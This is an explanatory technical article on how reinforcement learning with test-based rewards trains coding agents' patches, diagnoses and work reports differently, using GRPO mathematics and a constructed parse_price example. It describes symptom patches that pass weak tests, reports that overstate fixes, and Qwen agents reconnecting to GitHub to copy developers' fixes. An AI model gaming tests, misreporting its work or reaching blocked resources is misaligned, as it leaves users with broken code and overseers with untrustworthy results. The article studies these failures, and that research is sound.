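# How reinforcement learning rewards explanations and code edits differently in coding models

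## What does a coding agent write, and what does its training check?

A coding agent is a large language model with tools to search a project's files, change them and run commands. A developer gives it a task, often a bug report, and the agent works on the code until it has a change to propose. Along the way it also writes a lot of prose, including working notes, remarks on what is wrong with the code, and a closing message about what it did. Developers want that prose. *AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) describes how Microsoft's Copilot agent proposed a fix for the public .NET project, and how the lead developer, not satisfied with the patch alone, asked "what causes us to get into this situation in the first place?" An explanation and a working patch are separate products, and judging their quality takes different checks.

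### One session from start to finish

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program sends the model the task and the conversation so far, and the model replies with either a tool request or a message for the user. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model replies with a message instead, which may happen after one tool call or hundreds.

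The model usually writes private reasoning first. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, a Claude model uses this reasoning to restate the problem, try approaches and drop the ones that fail. Users never see the raw text. At most they get a summary written by a different model, and many Claude models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's interface, in Bolin's example, returns a summary alongside an encrypted block. Outsiders who study these models' reasoning are therefore working from summaries. By contrast, anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read everything it generates.

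The diagnosis is the model's statement of what causes the bug, made before it edits the code. It can appear in the private reasoning, in a short progress update that the user can read, or in both. Anthropic gives a sample update that begins "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token" and is followed immediately by a call to the editing tool.

A coding agent makes tool calls throughout a session, because it can hardly say what is wrong before it has opened a file. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for fixing a failing test: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit, and run the tests again. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 sessions by 19 agents on the same 500 bugs and found that agents that made their first edit later tended to fix more of them. This is a correlation, and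 the agents differ in many other ways.

An edit is a tool call that changes a file, and the edits together make up the patch. After editing, the agent writes a work report, a message describing what it changed, why, and what it verified. The standard prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes instructions to explain the change quickly, then give more detail on where and why the agent made it, and to cover the root cause, "not just a symptom". The model receives these instructions while it works, and they don't show whether anything in its training rewarded following them.

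### Four stages of training

*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes the first stage of training, called pretraining. The network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and training adjusts its numerical weights to reduce the error. For coding models, some developers add a second phase that uses material closer to the job. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes turning GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, into examples that contain a problem description, the surrounding code and the edit. At this stage, explanations and edits are both text to predict, and much of that text comes from people who presumably knew what they were fixing.

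In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. For an agent, the example is often a whole session, including its prose. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, trains its model to reproduce the reasoning and tool calls in such sessions, but not the tools' replies. The model is therefore taught to write explanations directly, though it is less clear that anyone checks the explanations in the examples. The Qwen Team used agent sessions that had passed an execution check, which tests what the code does, so a session with a sloppy diagnosis and a working patch could presumably get through.

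In preference training, people or a model standing in for them compare several answers to the same request. In the classic version, a preference model learns from these comparisons to predict which of two responses a judge would prefer, and the developer then trains the language model towards answers that the preference model scores highly. Newer methods skip the separate preference model and train on the pairs directly. The effect can be large. In an early experiment that Türkoğlu cites, people preferred the answers of a preference-trained model to those of a model more than a hundred times its size. Explanations can affect the result at this stage because the judge reads them. The Qwen Team's judging model used a checklist that covered factual accuracy, usefulness and conversational style. But a judge can still prefer a wrong answer, and Türkoğlu advises engineers to test accuracy separately.

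The fourth stage is reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks itself. Each complete attempt, or rollout, includes reasoning, tool calls, edits and a final message. Each rollout gets a score, and training makes high-scoring rollouts more likely, including their prose. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final result, which for bug fixing usually means whether the edited code passes its tests. In the software-repair experiment in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), the agent works inside a real project over many turns, and a patch earns its reward only if it passes the project's own unit tests. These are small programs that call a piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one. An attempt that leaves no patch to test scores slightly below a wrong patch. *SWE-Universe* (2026) uses the pass-or-fail result of an evaluation script directly as the reward,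 including for the flagship model Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

This is the normal arrangement for bug fixing. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and lists execution, meaning compilation and tests, as the primary reward for both resolving reported issues and repairing programs. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to run tests by scoring how closely the model's patch resembles the one the developers merged, with a penalty for output in the wrong format. This is also an outcome reward, and it does not depend on the content of the reasoning.

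Tests suit this purpose because a machine can run them without human judgment. The Qwen Team inserted bugs into existing projects and kept a bug only if it made the project's tests fail and undoing it resolved the failure. This produced about 800,000 tasks, each with its own automatic check. No comparable procedure produces verified explanations for that many bugs.

Developers run the last two stages in different orders. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, preference tuning comes before reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues put preference training last, after the model had learned to work as a coding agent, because they considered a preference judge the reward most open to gaming.

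### A constructed example: parse_price

In a made-up example, a shop's software has a function, `parse_price`, that turns the text of a price into a number. It reads digits from the left and stops at the first non-digit, so it returns 1 for "1,200".

```python
def parse_price(text):
    return int(re.match(r"\d+", text).group())

def invoice_total(prices):
    return sum(parse_price(p) for p in prices)
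```

A test builds an invoice with one item priced at "1,200" and expects a total of 1200. It fails because the total comes out as 1. The refund form and the monthly sales report also call `parse_price`, but no test gives either one a price with a comma.

A root-cause fix removes the fault that causes the failure. Here it would delete commas inside `parse_price`, before the function looks for digits, so every caller would get the right number. A symptom patch stops the observed failure but leaves the fault in place. Here it would delete the comma in `invoice_total`, just before the call. The invoice test would pass, but a customer owed 1,200 would still get a refund of 1.

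*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes instructions that forbid agents from writing some kinds of symptom patch: catching an exception and ignoring it, clamping a bad result or replacing it with a default, and special-casing the failing example. *OmniCode* (2026) includes other kinds in its catalogue of failures, such as a fix in the wrong layer of the program and a fix that reaches only some of the affected call sites, and the comma patch is an example of both.

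The labels assume that `parse_price` should accept prices as people write them. If the project instead required callers to clean the text first, the edit in the invoice code would be correct and the refund form would have its own bug. The invoice test cannot distinguish between these cases. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) makes the general point that two patches can give the same expected output while following different rules, so the output alone is not enough to tell them apart.

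Suppose an agent takes on the failing test. It runs the test, opens both functions, and writes that it has traced the wrong total to `parse_price`, which stops at the comma, so any caller that passes a price with a comma gets the wrong number. Then it edits `invoice_total` to delete the comma there, runs the tests again, and reports that invoices now handle prices with thousands separators. Everything it wrote about the code is true, but it has submitted the symptom patch, and the session gets full marks because the tests pass.

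Other combinations are possible, and the score goes with the test in each of them:

| Diagnosis blames | Edit changes | Invoice test | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parse_price` (true) | `parse_price` | passes | full |
| `parse_price` (true) | `invoice_total` only | passes | full |
| the addition in `invoice_total` (false) | `parse_price` | passes | full |
| `parse_price` (true) | `parse_price`, with a typo that crashes it | fails | none |

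Real agents do something close to the second row. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 bugs that needed only a small patch but that all 19 agents failed to fix. The best agents found the right file every time. In 10 of the 12 cases, they made errors of architectural judgment, such as patching the caller when the fault was in the function it called. One of these bugs was in matplotlib, a Python plotting library that doubles a figure's resolution for display on some screens. It saved the doubled value, so each save and reload doubled the resolution again. The agent identified the doubling and edited four display files to prevent it. The developers fixed the bug with three lines in the code that saves the figure.

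In those cases the benchmark's tests exercised the faulty layer, and the patches failed. The constructed example differs because its only relevant test goes through the invoice. Real tests sometimes leave such a gap too, though how often depends on the project. For *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), one researcher read 50 patches that had passed a benchmark's tests and judged that 7 missed part of what the developers intended.

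### Three properties of an explanation

People who call an explanation of a bug "good" may mean that it has any one of three properties, and the `parse_price` session shows why distinguishing them is useful.

An explanation can be true of the bug, meaning that it correctly describes how the code behaves. A reader can check this without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. Kang and colleagues break such an explanation into the inputs that trigger the bug, the wrong internal state that results, and the observed symptom. For `parse_price`, these would be any price with a comma after the first digits, a return value of 1 instead of 1200, and an invoice total that is too low. Their system writes the conditions in a form a computer can run against a proposed patch. Such a check would have caught the symptom patch if it fed comma prices straight into `parse_price`.

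An explanation may also be faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the model's output rather than just sounding plausible. The agent wrote that it had traced the total back to `parse_price`. It may have done so, or the comma in the failing test may have resembled many bugs in its pretraining data, and the model may have produced the edit straight away without the tracing it described. The diagnosis of the bug is correct either way. Faithfulness is probably the hardest property to check, because the evidence is inside the network, and a user who sees only a summary of the reasoning has even less to check. Türkoğlu notes that in a well-known early study of models writing out intermediate steps, the researchers left open whether those steps showed that the network was actually reasoning.

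Finally, the edit may or may not match the explanation. One can check this by seeing whether the patch changes what the agent blamed in its diagnosis. In the `parse_price` session, it doesn't. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes cases in which an agent reasons correctly but implements its conclusion incompletely, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that the agent cut corners. An explanation can also match the edit and still be false. If an agent wrongly blamed the invoice code for failing to clean its input, and then changed that code to clean it, the edit would match the false diagnosis. The explanation would also be faithful if the agent really arrived at the edit that way.

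Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards grades a coding model's edit by running tests and leaves its explanation mostly ungraded. The model learns to explain fluently largely from imitation and from judges' preferences. Training can therefore make a model good at diagnosing bugs in prose and at passing tests without requiring its edits to match its diagnoses.

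## Why would a pass-or-fail score shape the diagnosis and the edit differently?

The claim that explanations and edits can come apart under an outcome reward rests on five premises:

1. In reinforcement learning on bug fixing, a rollout's score depends only on whether the edited code passes its tests.
2. Training applies that one score to everything the model wrote during the rollout, prose included.
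3. The diagnosis comes before the edit. It can change the score, but only by changing which edit the model makes.
4. The work report comes after the last edit, so nothing in it can change the score.
5. Some edits leave the fault in place and are still at least as likely to pass the tests as a root-cause fix.

If all five premises hold, training pushes the model towards edits that pass and towards diagnoses that tend to come before such edits, whether or not the diagnoses are true. It doesn't consistently push the report in any direction. Premises 1 and 5 concern how developers train their models and how good their tests are, so only evidence can settle them. The other three follow from how the training algorithm works, and a little mathematics is enough to check them.

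### How one score reaches every token

We can divide a rollout into a diagnosis $d$, an edit $e$ and a work report $s$. An agent may make several edits with notes in between, and those notes can influence the later edits, so $d$ is all the prose before the last edit. The edit $e$ is the finished patch, including the decision to stop working on it, and $s$ is whatever the model writes afterwards. The reward $R(e)$ is 1 if the patched code passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

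A language model picks each token at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights $\theta$ and on the text so far. The probability of a whole rollout on a task $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(d,e,s\mid x)=\pi_\theta(d\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(e\mid x,d)\,\pi_\theta(s\mid x,d,e)$$

Tool outputs are missing from the formula because the model doesn't write them. Training tries to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$, which here is just the pass rate. The policy gradient is the standard formula for the direction in which to move the weights:

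$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(e)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(d,e,s\mid x)\big]$$

The second factor is the change in the weights that would make this particular rollout more likely. In practice, then, the trainer samples some rollouts and nudges the weights towards each one in proportion to its score. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the gradient splits into a part for each piece of text:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(e)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(d\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(e\mid x,d)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(s\mid x,d,e)\big)\big]$$

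The same $R(e)$ multiplies all three.

In this raw form a failed rollout scores 0 and has no effect on the weights. Developers usually prefer to compare each rollout with other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular way to do this, called Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The model attempts the task $G$ times, and rollout $i$ gets an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

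$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose six of ten rollouts pass. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +0.82 and each failing one gets −1.22. If nine of ten pass, the passing rollouts get only +0.33 each and the single failure gets −3. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises dividing by the standard deviation because this gives extra weight to tasks that are very easy or very hard for the model. If all ten pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReCode*.

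GRPO then gives every token in a rollout the rollout's advantage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) state in a formal remark in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that a token's advantage does not depend on its position in the response. If a passing test in the earlier `parse_price` session brought an advantage of +0.82, the same value would go to the true sentence about `parse_price`, the tokens that delete the comma in `invoice_total`, and the closing message about thousands separators.

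Researchers use this method to train real coding agents. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on bugs from public Python projects, with ten rollouts per bug (*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A rollout earned 1 if its final patch passed the validation tests and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty if it ran past a set number of steps. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that still gives each rollout a single advantage. The model fixed 11% of the bugs on a standard benchmark before fine-tuning, 20% after fine-tuning on its own successful attempts, and then 39% after reinforcement learning.

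Golubev and colleagues list credit assignment among the main unsolved difficulties. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of a rollout to reinforce for its final score. A session can run to thousands of tokens, of which perhaps thirty fix the bug, and GRPO does not distinguish those thirty from the rest. Golubev and colleagues call the resulting updates noisy and inefficient.

The method works anyway because it averages over many rollouts. Updates to a useless remark cancel because it turns up in passing and failing attempts alike, while a useful step turns up more often in passing attempts and so becomes more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that GRPO raises the probability of success above the starting model's. The net effect that remains after averaging differs between text that comes before the edit and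 text that comes after it.

### The diagnosis: reinforced for its consequences

Both derivations use one fact about probabilities. Whatever the weights are, the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so a change that makes some texts likelier must make others less likely. In symbols, for any piece of text $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}_z[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z)]=\sum_z\pi_\theta(z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z)=\nabla\sum_z\pi_\theta(z)=\nabla 1=0$$

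If every text got the same score, the pushes would cancel exactly. Only differences in score move the model.

Now take the diagnosis part of the gradient and hold the diagnosis fixed. The model may follow it with various edits, some of which pass. Let $V(d)$ be the pass rate after diagnosis $d$, averaged over the edits that the model would make next, and let $\bar V$ be the overall pass rate. The diagnosis part becomes

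$$\mathbb{E}_d\big[(V(d)-\bar V)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(d\mid x)\big]$$

Training therefore reinforces a diagnosis according to how much it raises the chance of passing. The formula has no term for whether the diagnosis is true, so truth can affect training only through $V(d)$, if true diagnoses lead to edits that pass more often.

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, reach the same result by a different argument. They show that when several rollouts in a group begin with identical text, GRPO in effect scores that text by the mean reward of those rollouts. (Their proof assumes DAPO's way of averaging over tokens and one update per batch.) Suppose five of ten rollouts pass, and four of the ten begin with the same diagnosis, but only one of those four passes. The passing rollout has an advantage of +1 and the other three have −1, so the shared diagnosis gets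 −0.5 on average. The model becomes less likely to write that diagnosis, which Sullivan and Koller regard as a defect because it also makes the successful rollout rarer. If the diagnosis is correct but the model usually follows it with a bad edit, training discourages the diagnosis because of the edit.

When Fan and colleagues inspected model solutions to programming problems, they found some sound reasoning whose code failed because of something as small as a missing import, and some flawed reasoning whose code passed the tests by luck. They describe such cases as a small minority in their data, where good reasoning and correct code usually went together. But their problems were self-contained exercises, with no shared function to patch around.

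How much this matters depends on a condition that Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made explicit. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance of full reward after correct reasoning and $\beta$ the chance after incorrect reasoning. For large groups, the average advantages are

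$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{correct}]=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{incorrect}]=\frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, GRPO makes correct reasoning more common, although the reward never looks at the reasoning. Wen and colleagues take this as an assumption, on the ground that pretraining gives models strong logical habits, so good reasoning leads to right answers more often than bad reasoning does.

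This is the best theoretical reply to the argument, and it is quite convincing for mathematics. A wrong derivation can reach the right number, but it would be strange if wrong derivations did so more often than right ones. That assumption is less secure for bug fixing, because an edit can pass a test without removing the fault. The algebra allows $\beta$ to be the larger of the two, in which case, by the same theorem, training makes correct reasoning rarer.

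The edit's part of the gradient has a similar form. Given a diagnosis, an edit competes with the other edits that the model might have made at that point:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d,e}\big[(R(e)-V(d))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(e\mid x,d)\big]$$

Training makes an edit more likely if it passes the tests more often than other edits that follow the same diagnosis. The reward has no term for whether the edit addresses the cause given in the diagnosis, so a mismatch is penalized only if it makes the tests fail.

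### The report: no steady push

By the time the model starts its work report, the patch is final and so is its reward. Hold $d$ and $e$ fixed and average over the reports that the model might write. The reward is then a constant and comes out of the average, and the rest is zero by the same fact as before:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(e)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(s\mid x,d,e)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{d,e}\Big[R(e)\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(s\mid x,d,e)]}_{=\,0}\Big]=0$$

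A pass-or-fail score depends only on the edit, so it favors neither an honest report nor a false one. Both get the same positive advantage after the same passing patch and the same negative advantage after the same failing patch. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this, because the mean and standard deviation also depend only on the edits.

The report still receives an advantage in every rollout, even though it can't have affected the result. This happens because GRPO with an outcome reward places the score at the end of the whole output, after the report, and so treats the report as if it had contributed. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with process rewards, in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards that come at or after it. If a trainer placed the test result at the edit and used that rule, the report's advantage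 would be exactly zero in every rollout instead of zero on average.

Some training recipes include hardly any report writing. In Golubev and colleagues' setup, the agent ends a session with a `submit` command that takes no arguments, and it writes no separate closing message to a user. A model trained this way must have learned to write work reports elsewhere.

A zero average doesn't mean that reports stay as they were, and there are several ways for reinforcement learning to change them.

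The most basic is sampling noise. The zero is an average over infinitely many rollouts, while a real update uses only a few. Chen and colleagues analyse the extreme case in which a coin flip decides each reward. The advantage then averages zero, but it is rarely zero in any one rollout. For groups of ten, their formula gives it an average magnitude of about 0.94. Reports that happen to accompany passing patches in a given batch therefore become somewhat more likely, regardless of their content. These changes should mostly cancel out over many updates, though they can still shift the model's style.

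GRPO's clipping rule can add a bias to the noise. To keep training stable, clipping stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once the change passes a set limit. *Spurious Rewards* reports that GRPO with random rewards improved one Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with true rewards. It attributes this to clipping, which can strengthen habits the model already had from pretraining. Chen and colleagues disagree about the cause and calculate that the bias from clipping carries no useful learning signal, but they find that clipping under random rewards makes a model's output less varied. The wording of a report has no bearing on the score, so it is rewarded almost as if at random. Training might therefore make the model's existing reporting style more uniform, but none of these experiments measured reports.

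Shared parameters probably matter more. The report's own term is zero in the derivation, but the model writes the report with the same weights it uses for the diagnosis and the edit, whose terms are not zero. If training makes the model's working notes shorter and more confident, the closing message may well change in the same way. This can help as well as harm, because a model that gets better at tracing a wrong total through a program has more true things to report. In either case the change is a side effect, and nobody has checked it against what the agent did.

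The last exception is length normalisation. In its original form, GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, $n_i$. Leaving out clipping and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of rollout $i$. The report is part of the rollout, so its length now changes the weight on every token, and the weight no longer factors out of the average over reports. For example, if a rollout has 800 tokens before the report, a 200-token report brings the total to 1,000 and a 1,200-token report brings it to 2,000, so each token counts twice as much with the short report. Training therefore raises each token's probability more with the short report when the patch passes, and lowers it more when the patch fails.

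*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identified this bias and also found it in five open-source implementations of an older method. It proposes Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by length and made incorrect responses substantially shorter in experiments on mathematics. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also shows incorrect responses growing longer than correct ones when a small Qwen model is trained with GRPO's averaging. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so tokens in short and long rollouts have the same weight, which depends only slightly on the length of any one report.

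For coding agents, the effect on reports is probably small. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the pushes from correct and incorrect responses roughly balance within a single GRPO step. Agent sessions are also long. If 20,000 tokens come before the report, the same choice between 200 and 1,200 tokens changes the weights by only about 5%. The bias also affects only length, so it could make reports shorter or longer without making them more accurate.

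### The parse_price example in numbers

Suppose the real `parse_price` is more complicated than two lines, and other parts of the shop depend on its quirks. A root-cause fix changes this shared function and sometimes breaks a test elsewhere, so it passes 50% of the time. A symptom patch touches only the invoice code and passes 70% of the time. The model diagnoses the bug correctly in 80% of rollouts, and in those it makes each kind of edit half the time. When it gets the diagnosis wrong, it always patches the symptom.

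After a correct diagnosis, the pass rate is the average of 70% and 50%, which gives a score of 0.60. After a wrong diagnosis it is 0.70. Overall the model scores

$$0.8\times0.60+0.2\times0.70=0.62$$

After a correct diagnosis, the symptom patch scores 0.10 above the mean of 0.60 and the root-cause fix scores 0.10 below it. Training therefore moves the model's edits towards the symptom patch, even though it has identified the real fault.

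The diagnosis also does badly, since a correct one scores 0.02 below the overall average and a wrong one 0.08 above it. GRPO divides these differences by a standard deviation of about 0.49, which gives average advantages of −0.04 and +0.16. In Wen and colleagues' theorem, this is the case where $\alpha=0.60$ and $\beta=0.70$, so their condition fails and the sign flips. The wrong diagnosis scores higher because it happens to always lead to the edit that passes more often, not because it is false.

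This preference emerges only over many groups, so a trainer would have trouble seeing it in a single one. A group of ten rollouts contains about two with wrong diagnoses, and if one of those two fails, the wrong diagnoses average 0.50 in that group and look worse than the correct ones.

The pressure on the diagnosis fades as the edits shift. Let $q$ be the share of symptom patches after a correct diagnosis, $m$ the pass rate of symptom patches and $r$ that of root-cause fixes. Then the difference in value between a correct and a wrong diagnosis is

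$$V(\text{correct})-V(\text{wrong})=(1-q)(r-m)$$

At the start this is $0.5\times(-0.2)=-0.10$, and it shrinks to zero as $q$ approaches 1. Once the model always patches the symptom, every diagnosis earns 0.70, so whether the model writes that `parse_price` mishandles commas has no effect on its score. If imitation and preference training taught it to write careful diagnoses, it can keep writing them even when its edits ignore them.

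How much of the habit survives depends on whether the diagnosis or the edit changes faster. A simplified model with just two adjustable numbers gives a rough guide. One number sets the odds of a correct diagnosis, and the other sets the odds of a symptom patch after it. Plain policy-gradient training initially pushes the edit two and a half times as strongly as the diagnosis. By the time symptom patches have risen from 50% to 90% of the edits after a correct diagnosis, correct diagnoses have fallen from 80% to about 64%. A real network has billions of weights and trains on thousands of bugs, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show that weak tests may do some damage to diagnosis before they stop affecting it.

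Now suppose the project has better tests, but the model and training method stay the same. One test sends "1,200" to the refund form, and another sends it to the sales report. Most symptom patches now fail, but 20% still pass because they delete the comma in every caller. The root-cause fix passes 50% of the time, as before.

| | Weak tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom patch passes | 70% | 20% |
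| Root-cause fix passes | 50% | 50% |
| Average score after a correct diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Average score after a wrong diagnosis | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Overall average score | 0.62 | 0.32 |

A correct diagnosis now leads to an average score of 0.35, compared with 0.20 for a wrong one. After a correct diagnosis, the root-cause fix scores 0.15 above the average and the symptom patch 0.15 below. Training therefore pushes both the diagnosis and the edit towards the real fault, even though the trainer never reads the diagnosis. As the model makes more root-cause fixes, the gap between the average scores for correct and wrong diagnoses widens. It would grow from 0.15 to 0.30 if the model always followed a correct diagnosis with a root-cause fix.

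The formula has two factors, so good tests alone are not enough. If the model starts out always patching the symptom, then $1-q$ is zero and even excellent tests give the diagnosis no signal until the model tries something else. More generally, the diagnosis must affect the edit to get a signal. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found puzzle tasks on which a model's answer hardly depended on the reasoning it wrote first. On such tasks, no outcome reward can improve the reasoning much.

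If symptom patches and root-cause fixes both passed the tests 95% of the time, $r-m$ would be zero, and training would not consistently push the diagnosis or the choice of edit in either direction. About 60% of groups of ten would also consist entirely of passes and provide no training signal. The model would keep whatever preference it had from earlier training, good or bad.

An outcome reward doesn't grade the explanation, but it still trains it, because every update changes the probability of the diagnosis and the report along with that of the edit. The report changes mostly as a side effect, while the diagnosis becomes more or less likely depending on whether the edits it leads to pass. If the tests distinguish a repaired fault from a hidden one, this can improve the diagnosis. The argument for a split between explanation and edit therefore depends heavily on $r-m$, which is a property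 of test suites and has to be measured on real ones, some of which accept wrong patches.

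## What has graded the code, and what has graded the explanation?

The argument's first premise is that a rollout's score depends only on whether the edited code passes its tests. Several groups have published their training recipes in enough detail to check this. The open recipes nearly match it, though one never runs a test. At least one commercial recipe contradicts the premise.

### Four open recipes

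SWE-RL, from Meta, is the one without tests. Wei and colleagues give the model a bug report and the full text of the relevant files, and the model writes its reasoning followed by its edits. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format}\\ \operatorname{similarity}(\text{model's patch},\,\text{merged patch}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Python's standard `difflib.SequenceMatcher` computes the similarity between the two texts as a number from 0 to 1. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way fixed 41.0% of the 500 real issues from Python projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

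This reward is better than a weak test in one respect. If the shop's developers had fixed `parse_price`, a patch to `parse_price` would normally look more like theirs than a patch to `invoice_total`, so the root-cause fix would score higher even though both patches pass the invoice test. But the reward also gives a correct patch a lower score for looking different from the developers' patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 earlier studies, cites one in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' code, some by changing a different place.

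Wei and colleagues argue that a model given whole files has to find the fault before it can edit, so training "inherently teaches the model both bug diagnosis and repair generation". This is the indirect route from the derivation, in which a diagnosis earns credit through the edit that follows it. Their evidence, a higher solve rate and better scores on other tasks such as mathematics, is also indirect.

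*DeepSWE* (2025) describes the simplest test-based reward. Together AI and the Agentica team trained Qwen3-32B on 4,500 tasks using only reinforcement learning. A patch earns 1 if it passes every test in a selected sample of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The sample includes tests that failed because of the bug and tests that already passed and must keep passing. In 200 training steps, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%.

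Together AI found that an agent can produce a correct patch without knowing it. The agent may fix the bug in its first ten steps and then edit random files, and rewarding that rollout also reinforces the random edits. The developers therefore excluded any rollout that hit a limit on time, steps or length from the update. The agent has to decide that it has finished to earn its reward, but nothing it writes about the bug affects the score. Its reasoning still changed, and by the end of training the model often spent about 2,000 tokens on a single step when working out where the bug was and how to fix it, but only 100 to 200 on routine steps. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is what one would expect if useful reasoning is rewarded through the edit it leads to.

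Qwen3-Coder-Next earns its main reward for completing the task, which a script checks by running the code. The Qwen Team added two penalties. A rollout loses reward if it exceeds a maximum number of turns, and a separate penalty applies to the tokens of a malformed tool call. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* introduces the penalties by noting that a correct result does not imply good reasoning or tool use along the way. That concern is right, but the penalties cover only length and format, so a false diagnosis goes unpenalized if the rollout stays within the turn limit and its tool calls are well formed.

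Late in training, some of the Qwen Team's agents learned to reconnect the project to GitHub and look up the developers' own fix, so they didn't need to diagnose the problem. A rollout like that gets the full reward whatever the agent writes about the cause. The team then blocked any command that combined a repository link with a network tool, and its manual inspection suggested that this worked.

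In *BOOSTAPR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) completely separate the explanation from the edit. Their model first learns to imitate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written diagnoses and patches. They then train a reward model to predict how well a patch will do when someone runs it, with a deduction for large edits. The reward model receives only the diff (the lines added and removed, with a little surrounding code), not the bug report. Its prediction is the reward in reinforcement learning, which a second model divides among the edited lines. At this stage, the model being trained may output only a patch, so that "rewards reflect patch quality rather than explanation quality". The trained model fixed 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified, 22.9 percentage points more than the model they started from.

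In this recipe, the model learns to write diagnoses only by imitation. Reinforcement learning can change them only as a side effect, because the model never writes one during that stage. The design also ties the edit less closely to the bug. Without the bug report, a reward model can only score a change by its resemblance to others that passed, so a neat change to `invoice_total` could score well without solving the reported problem.

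None of the four recipes bases any of its bug-fixing reward on whether the diagnosis is true. Some research systems do, such as Fan and colleagues' ReCode, which also rewards the reasoning.

### How often do tests accept wrong patches?

The tests in these rewards mostly come from the developers' own bug fixes. Developers write such tests to confirm one particular patch, not to distinguish between all the patches an agent might propose (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-ABS*).

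*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project with the same lead author, tried to find out how often this matters. The researchers had GPT-4o write extra tests for tasks in SWE-bench Verified and in a smaller set called SWE-bench Lite. If an agent's patch and the developers' patch behaved differently on a new test, two of the researchers reviewed the case. They found 36 tasks with too few tests, including 26 in SWE-bench Verified, even though 93 professional developers had already checked the tasks in that set.

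One of the 36 comes from seaborn, a plotting library. The issue asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The only test had values missing from both. An agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two then had different lengths. The patch passed the test, but it crashes when only x has missing values. An agent that reported "the function now handles missing data" after this patch could have cited the passing test.

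UTBoost found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. Some come from outside the 36 under-tested tasks. The added tests caught 170 in Lite and 92 in Verified. The program that reads the test logs also caused errors, because it sometimes mistook a line of commentary for the name of a test. Repairing it exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the added tests also caught. A test-based reward in training also relies on a program that reads test results, so a fault in that program can reward a patch that failed.

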